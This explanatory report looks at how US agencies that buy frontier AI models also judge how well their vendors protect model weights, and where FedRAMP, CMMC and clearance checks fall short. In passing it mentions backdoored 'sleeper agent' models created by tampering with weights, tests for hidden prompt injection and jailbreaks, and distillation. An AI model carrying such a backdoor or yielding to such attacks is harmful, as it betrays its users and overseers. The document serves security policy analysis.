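# Government agencies assessing the security of AI vendors they also buy from

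## Which agencies buy frontier AI, and what securing model weights means

Since 2025 the US government has bought artificial intelligence (AI) from a few companies whose security it also has to judge. These companies, which include OpenAI, Google, Anthropic and xAI, are frontier developers, meaning they train the most capable general-purpose AI models. Their main government customer is the Pentagon (the US Department of Defense, which the administration has called the Department of War since September 2025), but they also sell to intelligence agencies and civilian departments. An agency that both buys from a vendor and judges its security is a buyer-assessor.

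When an agency assesses an AI vendor's security, it may want to know whether a cloud service keeps the government's data safe, whether users can talk a model into misbehaving, or whether a supplier could interfere with a product after delivery. Weight security is the narrower question of how well a developer protects every copy of the trained model from theft or tampering. An agency can have a good answer to one of these questions and know very little about the others.

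### What model weights are and why a state would steal them

A model of the kind behind ChatGPT is a very long list of numbers. The developer sets them by training, in which software works through an enormous body of text and other data and gradually adjusts the numbers to improve the model's outputs. The finished numbers are the model weights, and anyone who copies them can run the model without its developer. *Securing AI Model Weights*, published by the US research organisation RAND (2024), identifies two other things a thief would need: computing power to run the model, and the model's architecture, which is the comparatively small plan of how the numbers fit together. The thief might be able to infer the architecture from the weights.

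Stealing a model's weights saves a thief a lot of money. According to figures RAND collected, the computing used to train GPT-4 reportedly cost $78 million, and Google's Gemini Ultra nearly $200 million, while running a model cost an estimated half a cent or less per thousand tokens (about 750 words). Developers have long since replaced both models and the costs have changed, but a thief still avoids the high cost of training.

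Someone who steals a model's weights can also run the model without the developer's safeguards. When Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 in May 2025, it described filters that monitor the model's inputs and outputs and block a narrow class of harmful information. Such filters protect the service the developer runs but have no effect on a copy running on someone else's machines.

Much of the debate is about weights, partly because they are a well-defined thing to guard. RAND's *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (2026) contrasts them with the know-how behind a model, which is spread across code, documents and people's heads and can leak in a short conversation. Weights are files, and those of frontier models are very large, so it is feasible to limit the number of copies and to notice when someone tries to move one.

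A foreign government might steal model weights partly to save time. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, put the American lead over Chinese models at rarely more than six to twelve months (reposted on the forum LessWrong in StanislavKrym, 2026, *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks*), and a successful theft could erase that lead at once. Another motive is to use the model for military or police work. In setting out its position on open-weight models (those whose weights the developer publishes), Anthropic cited a 2025 warning by Vice President Vance that authoritarian governments had stolen AI and used it for military, intelligence and surveillance purposes. Once armed forces rely on a model, an adversary also has reason to steal its weights because it can then experiment on a private copy to find the inputs that make the model fail.

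A rival can imitate a model without access to its weight files by collecting the model's answers and training another model on them, a method called distillation. Not every accusation of copying is therefore an accusation of stealing weights. The Next Web's *Anthropic details how Claude was misused for surveillance and weapons* reports that in September 2026 Anthropic accused the Chinese AI companies Moonshot and DeepSeek, among others, of copying its models. RAND still counts distillation among its 38 ways of getting at a model's weights, because the result can come close to a copy.

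### Who bears the harm

A thief who copies model weights leaves the original in place, so the developer can go on selling access. Its customers, including government agencies, may notice no interruption. The developer loses some of its advantage over competitors, but the theft may do more harm to people who never dealt with the company, such as those whose hospital or power supply an attacker disables with the model's help, or the targets of a surveillance system built around it. Amodei (2026) argues in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that whether anyone can use an AI system for a cyberattack or a biological weapon depends on the safeguards its developer puts in place. After a theft, the thief controls the safeguards on the stolen copy.

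The developer also cannot recall a copy of the weights. By 2024, RAND had counted at least one irreversible leak, and arguably two, of a model that was among the most capable of its time. It cited incidents at Meta and the French company Mistral.

A developer that weighs only its own losses will tend to spend too little on protecting its model weights, even if it is competent. RAND argued that when the consequences reach the wider public, the peculiar views of one company's security team can affect people far outside the company, and outsiders need some way to engage with the team's choices. Anthropic has accepted at least the premise that the consequences can reach the public. Its June 2026 proposal for legislation puts the unauthorised removal of a model's weights, or malicious changes to them, first in its definition of a "critical safety incident" (Anthropic, 2026).

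### How secure the weights are

The usual measure of model weight security is RAND's proposed scale of five levels, SL1 to SL5, which ranks defences by the attackers they can probably withstand. SL1 stops amateurs, and SL2 stops most low-effort, opportunistic attacks by professionals. SL3 holds against crime syndicates and insiders such as disgruntled employees. SL4 is a big step up because the attackers are now governments. It holds against most standard operations by the leading state hacking groups, and SL5 holds against most of the operations to which the most capable states give top priority.

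Each security level is a goal, and no certificate comes with meeting it. RAND recommended measures for each level after interviewing 32 experts, who largely agreed about the bottom of the scale but not at all about the top. Some thought the SL3 measures would be enough against any attacker, while others thought no system would ever seriously hinder the most capable states. In 2024, RAND judged that SL5 was not yet possible and that reaching it would probably take help from the national security community. The first revision of *SL5 Standard for AI Security* appeared in May 2026. At every level, a single badly guarded copy of the weights undoes the protection of all the others.

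The speaker in *Security*, a talk put online by the research organisation FAR.AI, says that where the developers stand is "not publicly stated anywhere" and gives a personal estimate. Anthropic has at least named the attackers it means to stop. In May 2025 it reported that it was applying its ASL-3 standard, whose security half protects weights against non-state attackers, and conceded that the first version would almost certainly be imperfect. The underlying policy covered criminals, terrorists, corporate spies, the company's own employees and the broad, untargeted campaigns that some states run. It did not list states that target Anthropic specifically, which puts the aim at roughly SL3.

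*Anthropic is (probably) not meeting its RSP security commitments*, an online critique, questions even that claim. It reads the promise about corporate spies as covering espionage teams at Google, Microsoft and Amazon, which are much stronger opponents than an ordinary competitor. Anthropic revised the policy in 2026. The blogger thezvi reports in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that the ASL-3 protections remain and must now cover insiders. The post also says that Anthropic recommends SL4 to the industry as a whole, which does not mean Anthropic has reached it.

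In November 2026, Amodei announced that Anthropic had delayed training its next model by at least six weeks, to January, mainly to improve the model's alignment and "the security guarding its model weights", as quoted by StanislavKrym. No incident had prompted the delay. Amodei added that the company could wait longer if progress by January was unsatisfactory, according to CyberScoop's *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security* (2026). The delay implies that Anthropic did not think its security was good enough for the model it was about to build, at a time when government users already had access to earlier models.

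OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, from May 2026, relates the company's practices to legal requirements such as the European Union's AI Act. The company's own approach to severe risks remains in an older document, the Preparedness Framework.

All of this is either a developer's account of its own security or an outsider's estimate. A government agency with cleared staff and knowledge of foreign hacking operations could assess that security better than either, but several such agencies are also the developers' customers.

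### What the agencies have bought

The Pentagon's Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office (CDAO) awarded OpenAI a contract worth up to $200 million in June 2025. On 14 July it announced three more with the same ceiling, for Anthropic, Google and xAI. The office would spend the full $800 million only if it took up every option on all four contracts, according to Breaking Defense's *Anthropic, Google and xAI win $200M each from Pentagon AI chief*. The money was for agentic AI, software that carries out a task in several steps instead of only answering a question.

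The CDAO's announcement, reprinted in Intelligence Community News' *CDAO partners with frontier AI companies*, presents the deals as partnerships in which the department would gain experience with the models and the companies would better understand national security needs. By then the office was also supplying commercial models to military commands and headquarters staff through an Army workspace, and to others through data platforms such as Maven Smart System.

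OpenAI and xAI both used their awards to launch "for government" units. Mathews (2025) reported in *Elon Musk spent months slashing federal contracts* that xAI promised custom models for classified settings and engineers with security clearances to support them. xAI had also joined the General Services Administration's schedule, a government-wide catalogue, so any federal office could now buy its products. Google offers Gemini for Government, and OpenAI offers ChatGPT Mil. Anthropic's Claude reached classified networks as part of the Maven tools made by Palantir, a defence software company.

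In December 2025 the Pentagon opened GenAI.mil, a portal through which it plans to offer commercial models to more than three million service members, civilian employees and contractors. Gemini was the first model on it, and ChatGPT and xAI's Grok joined on 31 August 2026 (Vincent, 2026, *Grok and ChatGPT join Gemini in Pentagon’s enterprise genAI portal*). The department had planned to add Claude too, until its dispute with Anthropic. Gemini, ChatGPT and Grok all have clearance for Impact Level 5, the Pentagon's grade for hosting sensitive but unclassified data. An impact level applies to the environment that will hold government data, not to how Google or OpenAI protects its model weights on its own systems.

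The Pentagon then moved to put the models on classified networks, announcing agreements on 1 May 2026 with SpaceX, OpenAI, Google, NVIDIA, Reflection, Microsoft, Amazon Web Services and Oracle. Anthropic was not among them. The SpaceX agreement brought in Grok because SpaceX now includes xAI, as the Office of Senator Warren (2026) pointed out in a letter to the Pentagon about the deals. The agreements cover Impact Level 6, for information up to secret, and Impact Level 7, which Federal News Network's *DoD strikes deals with major tech firms to deploy AI* (2026) describes as supporting highly restricted data. Breaking Defense's *Pentagon clears 8 tech firms to deploy their AI* (2026) reports that some of the eight already had contracts while others were still settling details, and that the department did not disclose what, if anything, it would pay.

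These agreements affect weight security because a model used inside a closed network has to run on machines in that network, so its weights must be there too. Each such deployment creates another copy to protect, and the government or its cloud contractors may share in protecting it. Emil Michael, the Pentagon's chief technology officer, told CNBC that the department had signed up open-source providers as well as proprietary ones. Some of the models may therefore need no secrecy, because anyone can already download their weights, though tampering is still a danger with both kinds.

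### Small sums, large stakes

The contracts are small relative to the developers' finances. OpenAI reported annualised revenue of $10 billion in June 2025 and had raised $40 billion from investors that March, according to Breaking Defense. Its Pentagon contract had a ceiling of $200 million, which was 2 per cent of a year's revenue even if the office had spent it all within twelve months. The same amount probably mattered more to xAI, which was then two years old. For the Pentagon, $800 million is less than 0.1 per cent of an annual budget of roughly $1 trillion. These comparisons exclude whatever the department pays for the portal and the classified deployments, but that undisclosed spending would have to be very large to change the conclusion.

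The Pentagon's stake is mostly in the work the models do. By May 2026 more than 1.3 million of its personnel had used GenAI.mil, and the War Department's *Classified Networks AI Agreements* credits the portal with cutting many tasks from months to days. This is the department's own estimate, and it had reasons to be generous. Still, an office that has reorganised its work around a model would feel its loss long before any savings appeared in the accounts.

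Michael called it irresponsible to rely on any one partner, and the department promises a system that "prevents AI vendor lock". Having more suppliers should reduce vendor dependence, the cost and disruption that an agency would face if it stopped using a particular vendor. It does less to reduce an agency's deployment interest, its stake in putting a product into use soon. That interest can be strong before any dependence exists, so a department that could drop any one of its vendors might still want to approve them all quickly.

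### Who buys and who assesses

Four agencies recur below. The CDAO is mainly a buyer, and spreads the models it buys through the Pentagon. The National Security Agency (NSA), which intercepts foreign communications and helps to defend the government's most sensitive networks, is both a buyer and an assessor. It has long assessed the security of technology, and in May 2026 Breaking Defense noted reports that it was using Mythos, an Anthropic model not then on public release. The General Services Administration (GSA) also has both roles, since it arranges purchases for the civilian government and houses FedRAMP, the programme that reviews cloud services for use by federal agencies. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the Commerce Department, is an assessor that tests developers' models and has no purchasing role of comparable size.

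Policy is pushing the roles of buyer and security assessor closer together. In June 2026 President Trump signed a memorandum on AI in national security. According to the White House's *Fact Sheet*, it directs the rapid adoption of the most advanced models from several vendors. It also offers willing companies partnerships to secure American AI against foreign threats. Officials ordered to get a company's model into service quickly may therefore also have to tell that company, or their own superiors, that its defences would not stop a foreign intelligence service. The question is whether depending on the vendor, or wanting to deploy its product soon, makes them less likely to reach that conclusion.

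## Which government security checks reach a developer's weights

Dependence or haste can bias an agency's judgment of weight security only if the agency makes such a judgment. Officials and companies use "security assessment" for at least five different exercises, and only one of them covers how a developer protects its weights.

### Government data in the cloud

Agencies mostly use AI models as a cloud service, on machines owned by Microsoft, Amazon, Google or another provider. FedRAMP is the main security check for unclassified data. The provider writes a security plan that describes the service and draws a boundary around everything the service depends on. An independent assessor, normally hired by the provider, tests what is inside the boundary against a federal catalogue of safeguards, such as encryption, access controls and logging. The assessor reviews documents, conducts interviews,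 runs scans and attempts break-ins. The number of safeguards required depends on how much harm it would do if someone leaked the government's data, altered it or made it unavailable.

FedRAMP's staff review the results, and an official at each agency then decides whether to issue an authorization to operate. Agencies can reuse the evidence, so the provider doesn't need new tests for every customer. The argument over Microsoft's GCC High cloud was about this kind of check.

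The Pentagon builds on FedRAMP with its own impact levels. The Defense Information Systems Agency reviews a cloud service against extra military requirements and approves it for data up to a given sensitivity. A military office that uses the cloud service still needs an authorization to operate its own system there. Its assessors write up their findings, for example that former employees' accounts still work, and a senior official decides whether the benefits justify the remaining risk. This decision is called risk acceptance, and the official may approve the system even if the findings are bad. Section 1521 of the 2026 defence act calls for mandatory timelines for officials who authorize cloud services, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Cyber and Artificial Intelligence Provisions in the FY2026 National Defense Authorization Act* (2026).

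These reviews can improve weight security as a side effect, because the safeguards cover any copy of the weights inside the boundary. But the government chose those safeguards to suit its own data. By that standard, a service that handles routine office documents needs only moderate protection, however valuable the weights on the same machines are.

### Government information on a contractor's systems

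Contractors also keep government information on their own computers. Standard defence contracts set rules for this through clauses from the defence acquisition regulations. The most important clause, 252.204-7012, covers controlled unclassified information, which is sensitive but not secret. A contractor that holds such information must follow a federal standard, NIST SP 800-171, which has 110 requirements. For years the Pentagon mostly relied on contractors' own statements that they met these requirements.

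The Pentagon uses the Cybersecurity Maturity Model Certification (CMMC) to check contractors' security. At Level 1, a company that holds only basic contract information assesses itself every year (Department of War, 2026). Level 2 covers the 110 requirements. Companies could assess themselves at first, but outside assessors take over for many of them from 10 November 2026. Level 3 adds 24 requirements aimed at "advanced persistent threats", patient and well-funded attackers who usually work for states. Assessors look at security plans, settings and records, and the contracting officer checks the company's status before awarding a contract.

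A developer that met CMMC Level 3 on all its systems would be much harder to steal from. But CMMC applies only to unclassified systems that process, store or transmit government information, and the developer proposes which systems those are. It may keep the Pentagon's documents on a small separate network, have an assessor certify that network, and leave the machines that hold its weights out of the assessment. Keeping sensitive documents separate in this way is good practice, and the Pentagon forbids contractors to put its information on any system they have not declared.

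A company needs a facility clearance to work with classified information. An agency or a contractor that already has a clearance must sponsor the company because the work involves secrets; the company cannot apply on its own. The Defense Counterintelligence and Security Agency, part of the Pentagon, then examines who owns and influences the company, has investigators check its senior managers' backgrounds, and makes the final decision. The company signs a security agreement, and inspectors return to check how it handles classified material. Some of these checks are relevant to weight security, since a foreign investor or a disloyal manager might also help someone steal a model. But a developer's commercial weights are not normally classified, so the inspectors have no particular reason to ask where they are.

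### Tests of the model

To learn how a model behaves, a tester sends it prompts and scores the answers. Tests may check whether the model invents facts, obeys instructions an attacker has hidden in a document, or drops its safeguards when a user presses it. Developers run many of these tests, and military test teams and outside researchers run others. The office that wants to use the model decides whether the results are good enough.

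DefenseScoop's *Experts worry about transparency, unforeseen risks as DOD forges ahead* describes an attempt to find out what testing the Pentagon had done before its 2025 awards. A defence official replied that the department would assess opportunities and risks during prototyping, and declined to elaborate. Anthropic pointed to public rankings of its models' resistance to manipulation and to a certificate for its management of AI, but did not describe any tests done for the department. Neither reply would help an agency estimate how hard it is to steal Claude's weights.

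Testers may also disagree about what counts as good behaviour. The Intercept's *The Pentagon Asked OpenAI for Artificial Intelligence Designed to Rarely Say No* (2026) quotes a contract document that provides for testing and refining OpenAI models with "minimal refusal rates". OpenAI and the Pentagon both say this was a draft and the final agreement has no such wording. A tester working to that standard would lower a model's score for a refusal that a safety researcher might reward. Neither assessment would require checking how the weights are stored.

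Behaviour tests might reveal tampering with a model's weights. Heidy Khlaaf, chief scientist at the AI Now Institute, warned in the DefenseScoop article about "sleeper agents", models that misbehave only under particular conditions. If an attacker altered the weights to create one, a tester might catch it, but only by happening to test under those conditions.

Capability tests measure the most dangerous things a model can do. A tester might have the model try to break into a practice network or answer questions that normally take an expert in biology. CAISI runs these tests for the government, often with the developer's cooperation, and developers run their own before releasing a model. A high score is a reason to protect the weights better, because a thief could do more with them, but it isn't evidence that the developer has done so.

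The Pentagon also arranged for the companies themselves to report such dangers. The Intercept's *AI Giants Work Hand-in-Hand With the Pentagon, Contracts Reveal* (2026) reports that all four developers were to provide "risk forecasting, and threat ideation exercises". Khlaaf told the outlet that letting companies report the risks of their own products was a conflict of interest. The department had good reason to ask the developers, who know their models best, but it would still need someone else to check their answers.

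### Inspection of the developer

An inspection of weight security would start with a list of every copy of the weights, including backups and copies researchers use for experiments, and every person and program that can read them. The inspector would compare the list with access logs, ask how the developer vets staff, and test whether anyone would notice a very large file leaving the network. A hired team might try to steal the weights as a test. To judge the results, the inspector would also need to know what foreign intelligence services can do.

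Developers' own security teams and the auditors they hire can do much of the work of checking how well model weights are protected. The developer then decides what to fix. In July 2025 the government had no standing programme, comparable to FedRAMP or CMMC, for inspecting the security of weights. An agency could inspect if the developer invited it, and might do so without telling the public.

President Biden came closer to establishing such a check in October 2023, when he ordered the Commerce Department to require reports from companies developing the most powerful models, including on the physical and cyber defences around their weights. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025, before the department had completed its rule for regular reporting. The order relied on what companies reported, and officials would have needed further authority to inspect the defences themselves.

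### One model, four copies

A developer that sells the same model to businesses and the Pentagon might keep four copies of the weights. The first is in its training cluster, the thousands of linked processors on which it made the model. The second is in a commercial cloud, where companies and the public use the model. The third is in a government cloud region, a group of data centres reserved for public bodies and their contractors. The fourth is on a classified network with no connection to the internet.

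Real arrangements are similar. Microsoft's Azure service with OpenAI's models won approval for the highest classification level months before OpenAI received its own Pentagon award, according to Washington Technology's *Pentagon awards multiple companies $200M contracts for AI tools* (2025). TechRepublic's *Four AI Powerhouses Land $200M Pentagon Contracts to ‘Support US Warfighters’* mentions isolated Google systems authorized for secret and top secret work. Some developers adapt the model for government, as Anthropic does with Claude Gov, but the adapted weights would probably be worth about as much to a thief as the original weights.

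The table shows which checks examine the place where each copy is kept.

| Check | Training cluster | Commercial cloud | Government cloud region | Classified network |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FedRAMP | No | Only if the provider offers that service to agencies | Yes | No, unclassified only |
| Impact level and authorization to operate | No | Sometimes, for the least sensitive data | Yes | Yes |
| Contract clauses and CMMC | Only if government information is there | Mostly through FedRAMP, if government information is there | Mostly through FedRAMP | No, unclassified only |
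| Facility clearance | Owners and managers, but not the cluster | Owners and managers, but not the cloud | Owners and managers, but not the cloud | Yes, where a contractor handles the secrets |
| Behaviour tests | No, answers only | No, answers only | No, answers only | No, answers only |
| Capability tests | No, answers only | No, answers only | No, answers only | No, answers only |
| Inspection of weight security | Would cover it, but no rule required it | Would cover it, but no rule required it | Would cover it, but no rule required it | Would cover it, but no rule required it |

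The government checks the copies of the weights nearest to its own data and mostly ignores the rest. This is sensible if the aim is to protect the data, but it does much less to prevent theft of the weights, because a thief needs only one copy and can choose the easiest to steal. The training cluster may well be an easier target than a classified network, because researchers need to work with the weights there and the developer cannot completely disconnect the cluster from the outside world without slowing its own business.

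The cluster is also where tampering would do the most damage. An attacker who altered the weights before the developer sent them out would alter all four copies, and the Pentagon's guards would carry the altered model onto the classified network. So even an agency that cared only about its own deployment would have a reason to examine the developer's cluster.

The gap is probably smallest for Google, which both trains its models and runs the cloud that serves them. If Google uses the same staff and safeguards for both, an assessor who examines its government service will also learn something about its training systems. An assessor who examines OpenAI's models on Azure learns mostly about Microsoft.

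### What kind of agreements the 2025 awards were

The Pentagon made its four 2025 awards through "other transaction" agreements for prototypes, not ordinary procurement contracts. The Department of War's *Contracts For Jul. 14, 2025* (2025) lists three of them, with Anthropic, Google Public Sector LLC and AIQ Phase LLC. AIQ Phase is evidently a company through which xAI does business, since CDAO (2025) named xAI as a recipient on the same day. OpenAI's June award was the fourth, according to the official notice reproduced by the contract database HigherGov. The notices are explicit about the type of agreement, although DefenseScoop described the deals as a type of ordinary contract.

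An other transaction agreement is a binding contract outside the normal procurement system. NASA first used them, after 1958, and the Pentagon likes them because they attract companies that the usual paperwork would deter. The Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2024) reports that the Pentagon's actions under these agreements rose from 496 in the 2017 financial year to 4,391 in 2022. Many rules on competition and pricing do not apply, but national security requirements do. GAO (2025), Congress's audit office, notes that officials write the terms they think the government needs instead of starting from standard ones.

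Three of the clauses that normally cover a contractor's cybersecurity therefore did not apply automatically. The first sets basic safeguards for contract information. The second, 252.204-7012, protects controlled unclassified information and requires contractors to report cyber incidents. The third is the CMMC clause, but the awards came before its current version took effect on 10 November 2025 (Federal Register, 2025). Mondaq's *Department of Defense Releases Long-Anticipated Final Rule* explains that program managers then had three years to decide whether a contract needed CMMC, and that purchases of purely off-the-shelf products were exempt. According to PubKGroup's *Cyber and Other Transaction Agreements*, Katie Arrington, the Pentagon's security chief for acquisition, has said that other transaction agreements will also be subject to CMMC.

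The Department of Defense could still write similar protections into each agreement, and in some cases it had to. Its *Other Transactions Guide* (2023) says officials "shall" follow the industrial security rules if the work involves classified information. If it involves controlled unclassified information, they "shall" follow the department's own instruction on handling it and "should" make sure the company's internal systems comply with NIST SP 800-171. The guide also warns against assuming that no federal law applies to these agreements, because laws on security and export control still do.

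These requirements probably applied to at least some of the work. The Intercept found that the four developers could receive test data drawn from military uses, briefings on operations and threats, and plans for adopting AI. A company that received sensitive material of this kind would have had to protect the systems that stored it. The requirements would not have covered the company's training cluster if it kept the material off that cluster.

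### How much an agency had to examine

Under the rules in force in July 2025, the Pentagon had to check the systems that would hold government information, including any cloud or classified network where it wanted to run a model. Those checks would have covered some copies of the weights. The Pentagon did not have to examine how any of the four developers protected the weights in its training cluster or commercial service, or even ask where the other copies were.

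Officials were free to ask for more. The Intercept obtained over 400 pages of documents on the four agreements and reports no clause about weight security, but the government had heavily redacted the documents, so such a clause could exist. OpenAI's amended agreement of February 2026, which extended its work to classified networks, has a fully redacted section called "System Oversight" that may or may not cover weights.

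Jack Shanahan, a retired general who once led the Pentagon's AI centre, wanted to know whether the developers had given the government their weights. He told DefenseScoop that this would be "a big deal" because the government could then do much more with the models. Anthropic replied that it does not share its weights. Having the weights would let an agency study the model more closely, but would not show how the developer protected its own copy.

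After the awards, Congress ordered new security measures for AI, evidently because it thought the existing rules were incomplete. The 2026 defence act tells the Pentagon to write security requirements for the AI it buys. *CMMC For AI?* (2026), by the law firm Crowell & Moring, notes that section 1513 expressly includes model weights. The Congressional Research Service lists two related orders. One sets up a Pentagon team to write a framework for assessing AI models, including their security, and the other tells the NSA to write guidance on defending AI against theft and sabotage by foreign states.

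If no rule requires an agency to assess the security of a vendor's weights, an agency biased by its dependence on that vendor can avoid asking about it instead of softening a bad finding. From outside, such an agency is very hard to distinguish from one that never thought to ask or had no authority to.

### Why approval of a deployment looks like approval of the developer

When the government approves a service that runs ChatGPT or Claude, the assessor may have spent most of the time on a cloud provider's buildings, staff and software. People remember the model's name, so they take "approved for top secret" to be about OpenAI, even though the Azure approval was mainly about Microsoft.

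The companies' announcements do not clarify which checks reach the weights. Anthropic advertised "accredited" versions of Claude when it announced its Pentagon award. The word is reasonable for a product that has passed a government review, but a reader could easily take it as a judgment of the company. OpenAI's *Our agreement with the Department of War* says its 2026 deal has more guardrails than any earlier agreement for classified AI. The main guardrails it describes are "red lines" on how the department may use the models, not measures to protect them.

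Security checks on a classified network don't show how well a developer protects its weights elsewhere. Such a network is secure largely because it is cut off from everything else, including the developer's offices. The copy of the weights inside may be the best protected one in existence, but that protection does not extend to the copy in the training cluster. Because the checks are demanding, it is easy to assume mistakenly that officials who trust a system with classified information also trust the company behind it to protect its own secrets.

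An official may sign an authorization to operate knowing of many serious security findings, having decided that the work is too urgent to wait. Another agency, or the public, may learn only that the system was approved. Anyone who wants to use that approval as evidence about the security of a developer's weights would need to see the findings and know which copy of the weights the assessors examined.

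## How buying from a vendor can bias an agency's judgment of it

An organisation has an institutional conflict of interest when its own goals give it a stake in the outcome of a judgment that others trust it to make impartially. Much of the writing on these conflicts comes from medicine, where a university may own the patent on a drug and also run the trial that tests whether it works. The Institute of Medicine's *Conflict of Interest in Medical Research, Education, and Practice* (2009) describes the conflict as a risk that the financial interests of an institution or its senior officials will unduly influence decisions about the institution's main purposes, such as sound research.

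By this definition, a conflict of interest is only a risk of bias, and a university that has one may still run an honest trial. Similarly, even if the Pentagon has a conflict when it assesses Google or xAI, it may have judged both companies correctly, but outsiders have less reason to trust its assessments.

The medical definition is about money, and agencies don't earn money from Claude or Gemini. Their stake is that they depend on the vendor or want to deploy its model. But even in medicine, money often matters because an organisation needs it to do its work. In 2006 the American Academy of Family Physicians expected about 42 per cent of its next budget to come from the pharmaceutical industry. It concluded that giving up all that money would mean cutting services or raising members' dues by about $600 a year, to about $1,000. That dependence could make the academy reluctant to offend a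 drug company even if nobody there was corrupt. An agency that has built its daily work around one model is in a similar position.

The Institute of Medicine's criteria for how serious a conflict of interest is include how much discretion the institution has, how far it must account for its decisions, and how much harm a bad decision could do. By those criteria, an agency has a fairly serious conflict when it buys from an AI vendor and also assesses how well the vendor protects its model weights. The agency has discretion because experts disagree about what good security requires, it is hard to hold to account because it keeps its findings secret, and a theft of the weights could harm people all over the world.

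### Four related problems

An official's personal financial interest is a separate matter, covered by federal criminal law. Under 18 U.S.C. 208, as summarised in the Office of Government Ethics' *Acts affecting a personal financial interest* (1994), executive branch employees may not take a substantial personal part in a government matter that will affect their own finances or those of certain people close to them. An official who owns a lot of Alphabet shares or is negotiating for a job at Google should stay out of an assessment of Google.

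Federal conflict-of-interest law does not cover an official who wants Gemini to work because the office needs it. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Financial Assets and Conflict of Interest Regulation in the Executive Branch*, the federal rules concentrate on outside, personal financial interests and leave officials free to hold opinions about the matters they handle. This is sensible, because an agency needs staff who have views about its mission. The usual remedy for a personal conflict is for the official to step aside for a colleague, but this is hard to apply when the whole agency wants the product, because the colleague has the same stake.

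A contractor's organisational conflict of interest is a closer comparison to an agency's, because it belongs to the company as a whole. Subpart 9.5 of the Federal Acquisition Regulation, *Organizational and Consultant Conflicts of Interest*, directs officials to prevent "conflicting roles that might bias a contractor's judgment". In one of its examples, a contractor that helps a regulatory agency process licence applications should not also act as a consultant to the applicants. The rules would similarly restrict a consulting firm evaluating its own AI product for the Pentagon, but they apply to contractors and do not mention an agency evaluating a product it wants to use.

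The Pentagon, the GSA and NASA proposed fuller conflict-of-interest rules for contractors in *Preventing Organizational Conflicts of Interest in Federal Acquisition* (Federal Register, 2025). The proposal defines "impaired objectivity" to include any financial or other interest that gives a company an incentive to offer the government less than impartial advice. The definition doesn't cover agencies, but it would describe an agency that assesses its own vendor quite well. The proposal would also let officials accept this risk if they could manage it and expected the contract's benefits to outweigh it. The government has since rewritten much of the Federal Acquisition Regulation but left these changes out for now, according to Fox Rothschild's *Revolutionary FAR Overhaul*.

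Regulatory capture happens when an industry gains so much influence over its regulator that the regulator serves the industry. Companies may offer officials jobs, supply most of the expertise, or be the only people who attend meetings. An agency that buys from a vendor it assesses has an institutional conflict of interest even if the vendor does nothing to influence it. The Pentagon would have wanted Claude on its networks even if Anthropic had refused to meet Pentagon officials socially. The two problems can occur together, and a vendor that knows an agency depends on it may find the agency easier to influence.

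The fourth problem is specific to intelligence agencies. When the NSA finds a flaw in widely used software, it may prefer not to report it, so that it can use the flaw for its own spying. An agency biased by buying from a vendor, by contrast, may never find the flaw. The NSA also has less reason to hide flaws in how AI companies protect their model weights. A flaw in OpenAI's defences would help a foreign spy much more than it would help the NSA, unless the NSA wanted to monitor the spy.

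### Whether US law covers an agency's own conflict

The closest thing to a legal rule is a sentence in section 3.101-1 of the Federal Acquisition Regulation, which directs officials who deal with contractors to strictly avoid any conflict of interest or the appearance of one. GAO, which hears companies' complaints about federal contract awards, has applied this sentence to agencies themselves.

The Air Force once compared the cost of doing maintenance work itself at Wright-Patterson Air Force Base in Ohio with the cost of hiring a company. Its evaluators found every company's offer unacceptable, but 14 of the 16 evaluators held jobs that a company would have taken over. GAO upheld the companies' complaint. The Office of Government Ethics disagreed, because an exemption in the criminal law generally lets employees work on matters affecting the pay of a whole group they belong to. GAO's *Letter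 to OGE Regarding Conflicts of Interest in A-76 Cost Comparisons* (1999) replied that procurement officials must meet a higher standard than the criminal law sets.

GAO's *Department of the Navy--Reconsideration* (2002) extended the point to people who write the rules of a competition. A Navy employee and some consultants had drafted the description of the work and then helped prepare the Navy's own plan to do it. The Navy argued that the law presumes government employees act in good faith and that supervisors had checked their work. GAO accepted both points but still found a conflict of interest, reasoning that the rules on such conflicts exist to separate jobs that require neutrality from jobs in which people may take a side.

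That reasoning applies well to an agency that assesses a vendor it buys from, but in both disputes the government was competing with private companies for the work. GAO is also reluctant to find bias without a conflict of that kind. In a 2018 decision included in Wifcon's *Standards of conduct*, GAO required "convincing proof" and would not infer bad motives from circumstances. A company that complained only that officials had strongly wanted a rival's product would probably lose.

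Another decision in the collection shows how an agency's interest in deploying a service can appear in its written record. The Department of Homeland Security was buying cybersecurity services, and Northrop complained that Raytheon had an unfair advantage because it and a subcontractor had hired former department officials. In 2017 a senior procurement official waived any conflict, citing the importance of letting the programme office "move forward with obtaining the critical services". GAO held that the waiver had no effect on Northrop's complaint, because the part of the regulation that governs officials' conduct does not provide for waivers. It then accepted the department's own investigation, which had found no unfair advantage. The dispute was about fair competition and did not involve assessing a product's security.

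Courts offer little protection against this bias. In *Marshall v. Jerrico, Inc.* (1980), a company objected before the U.S. Supreme Court that an agency could recover its enforcement costs from the penalties it imposed. The Court allowed this nearly pure example of an institutional conflict because the officials were acting more like prosecutors than judges, so the strict neutrality expected of judges did not apply to them. Armstrong's *Chevron Deference and Agency Self-Interest* discusses how courts have been warier of agencies that interpret contracts in which they have a stake, but those cases are about what legal texts mean. A judge would have much more trouble second-guessing an engineer's opinion of a developer's access controls.

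None of these rules clearly stops an agency from assessing the security of a vendor it wants to buy from. Section 3.101-1 comes closest, but it is part of the ordinary procurement system, and the Pentagon made its 2025 AI awards outside that system. An authorization to operate is also not a contract award, so there may be no losing bidder to complain about it.

### The argument, premise by premise

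The case for expecting bias runs as follows:

1. The agency gains from putting the vendor's model into use.
2. An adverse finding about the vendor's security would endanger that gain.
3. The people who make the assessment answer to people who want the model in use.
4. The standard leaves the assessors room for discretion.
5. So the findings, or the decisions that officials base on them, lean towards approval.

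Agencies gain from deploying AI, but they gain less from any one vendor. GenAI.mil is already in wide use at the Pentagon, and officials have orders to adopt new models quickly. If Gemini and ChatGPT do much the same work, though, the Pentagon would lose little by rejecting one of them. It would lose much more by applying a standard that all its vendors failed. This could easily happen with the security of model weights, because every frontier developer faces the same state hackers. Competition between vendors therefore protects an agency's judgment best when one vendor is clearly worse than the others.

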